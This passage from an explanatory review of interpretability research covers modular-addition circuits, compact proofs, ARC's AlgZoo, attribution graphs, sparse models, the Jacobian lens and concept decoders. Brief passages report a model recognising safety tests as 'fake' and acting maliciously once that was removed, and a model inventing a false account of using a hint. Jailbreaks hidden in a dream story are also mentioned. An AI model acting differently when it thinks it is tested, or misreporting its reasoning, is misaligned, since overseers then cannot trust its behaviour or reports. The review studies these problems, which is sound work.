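Yip and colleagues also corrected part of the earlier account. In their main network, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, although the units were using the Pizza's method. A researcher who judged only by the intact network's scores would therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm. The Clock formula fitted better because most units also carried a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had seen the extra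 circles but thought they mattered little to the final answers, and had removed them before comparing the formulas.

The new explanation does not fit every network either. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, each unit's main frequency was the same on its input side as on its output side. In 54 of those 100, the angles also passed a test for roughly even spacing.

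### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In their account, the units of each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates spaced regularly round the circle, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. The sets are approximate because the frequencies need not divide the modulus.

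This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network has m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a 10 per cent lead with a modulus of 113, four frequencies are enough. With a modulus 100 times as large, eight are enough. The team found that the number of frequencies in trained networks does grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

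*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification, in which both algorithms compute the same map from pairs of points on a circle to a single point, but through different intermediate steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometry in a different kind of network, one that produces its answers as images.

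Both levels of description can be right, but the more general one predicts less. Someone who knows only that a network intersects sets of candidates can't predict whether it will fail on nearly opposite numbers once a researcher has removed all but one circle. That depends on whether the network multiplies or averages.

### From addition to shuffling

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a collection of operations that can be done one after another and can be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group. Doing any two of them in a row has the same result as doing a single one of the 120, and a network can learn to predict that single rearrangement from the first two.

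The circle does not carry over directly because the Fourier transforms behind it are specific to modular addition, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) notes. The paper proposes a general algorithm that represents each operation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The Clock is a special case, because a rotation is a two-by-two matrix and multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles.

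According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later trained networks on shuffles under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used cosets instead. A coset is a set of operations that have something in common. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five cards fall into five cosets of 24, according to where the top card ends up. A network could work out which coset the answer belongs to, do the same for the other cards, and so identify the rearrangement without multiplying any matrices.

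McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that networks use the matrix algorithm for all groups. They conjecture that their own blurred sets, which generalise cosets, cover shuffles as well as addition, but they tested this only on addition. Researchers had full access to all these networks and knew exactly what task each one performed, yet they still disagreed about the algorithm. They needed a way to measure how much an explanation left out.

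### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Jason Gross and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2024, in *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability*. They use an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it, then judge the explanation by how much computation the proof takes and how close that minimum is to the network's actual accuracy.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that the six-weight network gives the correct absolute difference for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. They could run all 10,000 pairs, which requires no understanding of the network. Or they could observe that if x1 is at least as large as x2, then H2 is zero and the output is x1 − x2, and that otherwise H1 is zero and the output is x2 − x1. This proof has only two cases and establishes 100 per cent accuracy. A proof that used only the fact that equal inputs give zero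 would be even shorter, but it would guarantee just 1 per cent accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that find the largest of several whole numbers. The transformers had attention but no multi-layer perceptrons, which are harder to summarise. Running every input for this task soon takes a lot of computation, since four numbers from 0 to 63 can make 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, inputs. According to Yip and colleagues, this work showed that a short proof must use more knowledge of the mechanism to give a useful guarantee.

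Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the perceptron in their Pizza network. Checking it by brute force means running all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Using the rectangles, they could put an upper limit on the error for every pair at once by going through the 512 units and measuring the gaps between their angles. The errors below are percentages of the average size of the exact area.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved upper limit |
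|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A limit below 100 per cent is informative, but these limits are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to what they still do not understand. Rectangles that overlap in one place partly make up for gaps in another, and the team has no quick way to calculate by how much. The limits also apply only to the perceptron's approximation of the area, so they do not prove that the whole network adds correctly.

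A tight proof that takes little computation to check is strong evidence for an explanation, because a false explanation would rarely allow such a proof. A loose proof is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the mathematician may have lacked a good way to combine the errors. A proof of accuracy also does not by itself provide variables that a person can name, or predict the effects of interventions that the proof does not cover.

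### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks fully. It contains transformers and recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but has not succeeded.

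ARC's idea of an explanation resembles a compact proof but does not require certainty. An explanation has to yield a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from a sample of its answers. If a network chooses between ten options, 10 per cent is a crude mechanistic estimate. ARC wants the mechanistic estimate to be at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate made by running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes, for the same amount of computation.

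The smallest network that ARC works through has two hidden units and ten weights. It reads two numbers, x0 and x1, and must give the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. After the first number, its units hold ReLU(x0) and ReLU(−x0). After the second, they hold ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1), the same pair that the six-weight network uses. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. On (5, 2), the units end at 0 and 3, the scores are −3 and 3, and the network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number.

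The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly off. The difference between its two scores is always a0·x0 − a1·x1, where the positive numbers a0 and a1 depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, any error in the relative size of a0 and a1 pushes the network towards the right answer. In the other two, a0 and a1 should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when x0 and x1 are almost identical. If x0 and x1 are drawn from a standard bell curve, the chance of an error is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. The error rate ARC measured is very close to that, and measuring it took far more computation than deducing it.

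### Counting surprises

ARC's second, stricter test of whether an explanation is complete is called surprise accounting. It measures how much coincidence remains given the explanation. A check that was equally likely to pass or fail adds one bit of surprise, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. For the network with ten weights, the bit counts are as follows.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
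|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten weights is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a0 and a1 is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That a0 and a1 nearly match in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation then leaves almost nothing about the accuracy unexplained. ARC counts an explanation as complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training performed, where each bit of selection halves the number of possible networks. ARC judges that the 40 bits of surprise plausibly match the selection, since training probably had to make a0 and a1 nearly equal, but it has not measured the selection directly. Measuring it may be difficult for larger networks, although the number of bits in the weights sets an upper limit.

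Checking the regions one at a time works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, which finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking each region separately. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as full understanding.

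### The network with 432 weights

The network that ARC has not managed to explain has 16 hidden units and finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Some of its units are easy to interpret, such as units 2 and 4, which together track the largest number so far (or zero, if all are negative). Unit 2 holds the largest before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the list begins 3, 7, 5, their values are approximately as follows:

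| Number just read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Three more units compare the latest number with the largest so far, and two of these leave one earlier number out of the comparison. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the largest only if that number was the largest, and the new value is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units and 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its own design. ARC has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and says producing one would be a major breakthrough.

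Others have tried since. One reader of the announcement found that four units closely follow a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest appeared, but had not yet examined ten of the others. Keane sorted the units into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons" and found that the network reaches 100 per cent accuracy if every input except the two largest is set to zero. Removing almost any unit seriously harmed the network's performance. Keane later posted code that treats the network as a series of simple linear steps once it is known which units are active, but was not sure that this met ARC's requirements. ARC had asked for correlations deduced from the weights, not observed in the network's behaviour.

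The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to describe. Researchers have explained a network with 227,000 weights but have not met ARC's standard for explaining one with 432. Part of the reason is that ARC's standard is stricter. Nanda and colleagues did not have to predict the larger network's accuracy from its weights. Modular addition, the task that network performs, is also unusually regular. Every number plays the same role on the circle, so a few formulas describe thousands of weights. In the smaller network, position matters, and units with similar functions have different connections.

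### Estimates without an algorithm

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives estimates for wide multi-layer perceptrons that are much more accurate than sampling with the same computation. The method carries an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. ARC is working on extending it to trained networks, and *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on those with two layers. In 2026 ARC announced a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks.

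A random network has no algorithm to discover, so estimating its average output well does not require a short list of meaningful variables. If ARC's approach succeeds on trained networks, an auditor could learn how often a network will do something without learning why. ARC accepts this and says that its approach may not deserve to be called "interpretability".

### Knowing the task in advance

In all the other cases, researchers knew what the network was for before they analysed it. This helped them decide what to look for. Sines and cosines are natural to try when arithmetic wraps round, as are running maxima when the task is to rank numbers. Knowing the task also let them check every answer, and both compact proofs of accuracy and ARC's estimates require someone to define which answers are correct.

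A stricter test of a method is to write a program, compile it into a network's weights, and see whether someone given only the weights can recover the program. Geiger and colleagues built a simple example, a network of 24 hidden units that compares pairs of shapes, and they knew which units held each comparison. Success on such a network is limited evidence about trained networks, because a person designed it. ARC's hand-built network and its trained one do the same task, but most of their units do not correspond.

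Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set a challenge that more closely resembled studying an unfamiliar network. He released a small transformer and asked people to find both the function that had supplied its training labels and the mechanism by which it worked. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes an attempt that found the mechanism but not the function. It argues that recovering the function from the network was infeasible because the network had not learned it. A description of a network's mechanism can therefore be correct even if it does not match the task its developers intended. A correct statement of the task can also be an incomplete description of the network. The network with 432 weights finds the second-largest number in a list, but a complete description would also have to account for the 4.7 per cent of lists on which it gives the wrong answer.

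## How much of a language model can be described over a useful range of inputs?

Nobody has described a language model as fully as ARC described its network of ten weights. Existing descriptions differ in scope. Some explain one output, such as why a model wrote "Austin" after a particular prompt. Others explain one behaviour, meaning how a model handles every input of a certain kind. A description of a whole model would have to work for any text.

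A description of one behaviour is useful only if its domain is wide enough to include inputs that nobody has tried, because otherwise it would be easier to run the model. The domain also has to be narrow enough for a manageable description to hold throughout, and people need to be able to tell when an input falls outside it. A domain such as "sentences built from these 15 templates" is easy to recognise but covers very little. "Requests for help with a crime" covers a lot, but nobody can draw its boundary exactly, so an auditor could not be sure whether a description of how the model treats such requests applied to a particular input.

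### A circuit for naming the right person

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Chen and colleagues and He and colleagues later used the same task to compare circuits.

The team worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one attention head sends along chosen connections with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, most of which carry out three steps:

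1. Nine heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Some do this by attending from the second "John" to the first.
2. Four heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads pay less attention to "John". They mainly pass on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself.
3. Three heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

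Two more heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The last eight are backups, which mostly start copying the name only when the three usual heads are disabled.

To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The full model scored the right name an average of 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. With the circuit alone, the difference was about 3.10, which corresponds to about 22 times as probable. The circuit therefore recovered 87 per cent of the difference in score.

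The team's harder tests make this figure less impressive. A smaller circuit, without backup heads or heads that lower scores, was about as faithful, so faithfulness could not show which circuit was more complete. The team then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the heads were removed at random or one group at a time. But an automated search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole preference the circuit was meant to explain.

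The circuit also covers only part of the computation on these sentences. The team left all the multi-layer perceptrons running, and the model could not do the task without those after the first layer. The score compares only two names. The model gives the right name an average probability of 49 per cent, and the circuit does not explain how the model divides the rest among other words. The model's success rate also depends on the test. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on its own version of the task, probably because it used stricter scoring or different sentences.

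Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure just outside its domain. The model relies on detecting which name is repeated, so repeating both should cause errors. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives someone a bottle of milk. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original sentences and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated John instead. The team acknowledges that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also can't fully explain the failures, because some heads attend to the second "Mary", which never occurs in the templates.

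### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An attention head can do quite different jobs in different texts, and single units are often polysemantic, so researchers have looked for better parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features, choosing a few at a time from a very large collection. In a simple version, feature i has the activation fᵢ, and the autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activations x as x̂:

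fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ and the direction dᵢ to make x̂ close to x, with a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading texts on which it is active.

A good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. In the earlier example of superposition, a layer stores x1 and x2 as the single number x1 − x2. An autoencoder with the features ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and the directions 1 and −1, reconstructs this number perfectly. But both features are wrong whenever x1 and x2 are present together.

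A transcoder is similar, but it reads the input of a multi-layer perceptron and predicts its output. Because its features replace a step of the computation, researchers can trace how a feature in one layer affects features in later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so if a model strengthens the same concept over several layers, one feature can stand for the whole sequence. In one example, an ordinary transcoder produced a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. This description is shorter, but it may leave out steps that the model takes.

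The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the small model had an average of 88 features active on each token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active features and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

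### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to one output, with arrows for their effects on one another. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They replace all the multi-layer perceptrons with the transcoder's features. The result is called the replacement model.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record how far the transcoder's output is from the real one at each point. They add these differences to the replacement model as fixed error terms.
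3. They freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at their values on that prompt.
4. They calculate the effect of each feature on later ones. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to another feature, it contributes 3 to that feature's input.
5. They remove the parts that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explained.
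6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. They change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the first step, the replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the team left out easy cases by testing only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent.

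After the third step, the two models agree exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because the team has added the errors back. If a perceptron outputs 3 and the transcoder predicts 2.6, the error term is 0.4, and adding it makes the total right whatever caused the mistake. If a researcher then changes an earlier feature, the error term stays at 0.4, although the real difference might be larger or smaller. Exact agreement is therefore no evidence that the graph shows the model's own mechanism, and that evidence has to come from the final step.

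These checks were moderately successful. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation (1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects in exactly the right order). The team also made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model with error terms. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The effects diverged further with each layer, and their predicted sizes could become very inaccurate. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed activations better.

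### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have produced this answer in two steps, by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or it might have used a memorised link between the two cities.

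The graph contains a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

The team then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce something other than a capital. Finally, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

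This last test is much like an interchange intervention on a variable for the state, and it is good evidence that the model uses such a variable on this prompt. It differs in that the team chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features, and they had to intervene more strongly in some swaps where the replacement wasn't a US state. The test also doesn't show how the model answers the same question about all other American cities.

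Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough and subjective, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in these examples, the graphs cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and Anthropic says this is also true for short, simple prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces these graphs for popular models with public weights, so outsiders can now look for other cases.

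### What the graphs miss

Many of the failures come from freezing attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but does not explain why the model attended to it. Researchers already know why this happens in much simpler models, where some attention heads find an earlier copy of the current word, here "Aunt", and attend to whatever came after it. A similar problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of the letter B beside the right option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

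Other failures come from the error terms. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write malware when the request was a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace the source of the refusal.

The second kind of failure is easier to notice. If most of a graph consists of error terms, the input is probably unlike the text on which the transcoder works well, so researchers know not to rely on the graph. But a graph that leaves out a decisive attention pattern can have small errors and look complete.

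### From one prompt to many

Ameisen and colleagues found that descriptions of single outputs do not easily combine into a description of a behaviour. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features of larger transcoders tended to be more specific. A graph for one of these prompts may therefore contain few of the features that matter for another.

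They had more success with addition, where they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer and another works out its last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which favours answers ending in 5. When the team suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts. The description correctly separates the last digit from the rough size, but it can't reliably predict the answer after an intervention.

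Testing every sum also exposed labelling mistakes. The team had thought, from ordinary text alone, that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 stood for any sum ending in 5. They suspect they make worse mistakes with features related to refusals, because nobody can list all the requests a model might refuse.

To describe a whole model, the team wants a map of connections between features that holds for every prompt. They can calculate these connections from the weights, but many are misleading. Millions of features share the same activations, so two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. When the team looked only at features that are active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For general text, they gave more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This removed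 many misleading connections, but it also tends to hide cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

### Splitting up the weights

Some researchers try to find better parts by splitting up a network's weights rather than its activations. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition, write the weights as a sum of simple components and look for components that each input needs only a few of. The weights into the hidden units of the six-weight network can be split as follows, with one row for each unit:

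| | All weights | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into H1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Into H2 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

On the input (5, 2), we can delete the second component and the output is still 3, and on (2, 5) we can delete the first. Here each component belongs to one unit, but in a large network a component might be spread over many. Researchers still need a good way to split the weights of ordinary language models, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026).

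### Training a model to be easier to describe

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes a concept less likely to be spread over many units.

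The models learned from Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of performance when everything else was replaced with its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

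One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole model, so the team is optimistic that someone could have traced it without knowing the task.

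Another circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. From this, the team predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a simple list with one opening bracket in ten tokens. The full model made this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The description therefore predicted behaviour outside the cases used to find it, which is stronger evidence than a good score on those cases.

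There are good reasons not to expect the same success with the most capable models. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team has had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team does not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

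Researchers have tried to use sparse models to explain existing ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with functions that convert each one's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the converted change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. These are early results from a model with four layers.

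*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. If this holds up, researchers could describe parts of a sparse model without first choosing a task.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a method that covers a much wider range of text but only part of what a model does. The lens turns the activations at one point in a model into a ranked list of words that those activations would tend to make the model say, now or later.

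The method uses derivatives, which measure how much a small change in the activations h at one layer would change the activations at the last layer. The team averages these derivatives over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J for each layer. They then read the activations with

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where norm rescales the result, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Unlike decoders that researchers train to answer questions about activations, the lens needs only the model's own derivatives.

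For example, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but in the middle layers the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" that were not in its answer. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. An auditor who looked only at the model's behaviour would have missed this. When the team removed the "fake" and "fictional" representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways that it had not before.

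The Anthropic team calls the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small amount of information available to many of the brain's processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. As evidence of a similar function, they report that once "France" appears in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When they blocked the J-space, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

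These results also show that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, along with most of the computation that produces grammatical text. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Averaging can also hide an effect that depends on context. In the six-weight network, raising x1 raises the output when x1 is larger than x2 and lowers it when x1 is smaller. If the two cases are equally common, the average derivative is zero, even though x1 affects the output in both.

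### When a simplified model leaves its domain

People who rely on a description of a model usually want to know what the model will do in new situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a model can predict this. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order. For example, the next closing bracket after "( [ ] {" has to be "}". The training data had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

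The trained models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets, and about 75 per cent accurate on sequences with deeper nesting. The team then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but on new arrangements its predictions often differed and were less accurate.

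One of the strongest patterns in the activations was whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is enough to tell depth 3 from depth 4 but not from depth 5. The simplified versions kept coarse patterns like this one but lost some finer ones, which the original seems to have needed only for harder cases, such as unfamiliar sequences.

A second simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. The team made the model attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so an auditor who trusted the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles such nesting.

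The team found similar gaps in code-completion models they had trained on Java, when they simplified one attention head at a time. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model to 75 per cent on repeated names in Java, and to as little as 61 per cent in other programming languages. But they found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. A change in the input can therefore invalidate one description and leave another intact, and researchers may have to test each kind of change separately.

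Building the simplified model from more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that some important features are only weakly represented. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives the example of a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, the network could still identify the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four directions.

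### Does everything in a network break down into features?

Most of these methods assume that a network's activations are made up of features. Lewis Smith, in his 2024 essay *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts that networks represent some things as directions in their activations but doubts that everything in them breaks down this way. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful because opponents can plan to chase the queen, but no part of the program stores such a rule. The habit results from the way the rest of the program works. A language model might similarly tend to flatter people without having a feature for flattery, and a search through a list of its features would then miss the tendency.

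One reply is that features can be useful even if they do not account for everything. The Texas features passed their tests, and that result holds whether or not the rest of Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks down into features. Lindsey and colleagues call their notion of a feature fuzzy and expect it to change as their tools improve.

Another is that a causal description does not need a separate variable for a tendency that follows from the variables it already has. Somebody who knew how the chess program scores positions could work out that it will bring its queen out early, just as Gao and colleagues worked out that their model would fail on long lists. Smith's objection therefore counts mainly against treating a list of features as a description of a whole model. To derive a language model's general tendencies, researchers would also need to know how its features interact on all kinds of text, but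 most of the connections that Ameisen and colleagues could interpret were for adding two numbers.

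## Can another model learn to translate activations into descriptions?

Most of the descriptions so far took researchers a lot of work for each prompt or task. Some have proposed training a second model to do this work instead. Anyone with the original model's weights can easily collect training data by recording as many pairs of activations and outputs as they like. They can then check the second model's predictions against the recorded outputs.

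### Predictive Concept Decoders

At Transluce in December 2025, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder and a decoder to answer questions about a language model with 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The system works as follows:

1. Llama processes a text, and the software saves the activations of one middle layer, which are 4,096 numbers for each token.
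2. The encoder scores these activations against 32,768 learned directions, which the team calls concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero.
3. The encoder turns the surviving scores back into 4,096 numbers.
4. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trained weights, receives these numbers and a question in English, and writes an answer.

In symbols, the encoder computes a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b), where TopK sets all but the highest scores to zero. If there were four concepts and the encoder kept two, the scores (0.2, 3, 1.5, −1) would become (0, 3, 1.5, 0).

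The encoder produces its list of concepts without receiving the question, so the list has to be useful for many questions. The decoder gets all its information about the original activations from this list. People can inspect the list too, because separate software labels each concept by examining the texts on which it is most active.

In the first of two training stages, the team cut web pages into passages of three consecutive 16-token pieces. Llama processed the first two pieces, the encoder compressed Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder was trained to predict the third. In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about its user, such as whether the user was married. They trained on 78 such attributes and held back two, gender and age, for testing.

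Once the first stage had used 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well on those two attributes as LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder receives the full activations. The team's decoder did poorly when they replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder they had trained separately.

They also tried three harder tests:

| Test | What the decoder had to reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, which trick a model into answering a harmful request | That Llama was about to help with something harmful | 50% success when the request was hidden in a story about a dream, and under 30% for every other method |
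| Secret hints, where the prompt supplies a large prime number that Llama does not know | That Llama used the hint | Much better than asking Llama, which tended to invent a clever trick |
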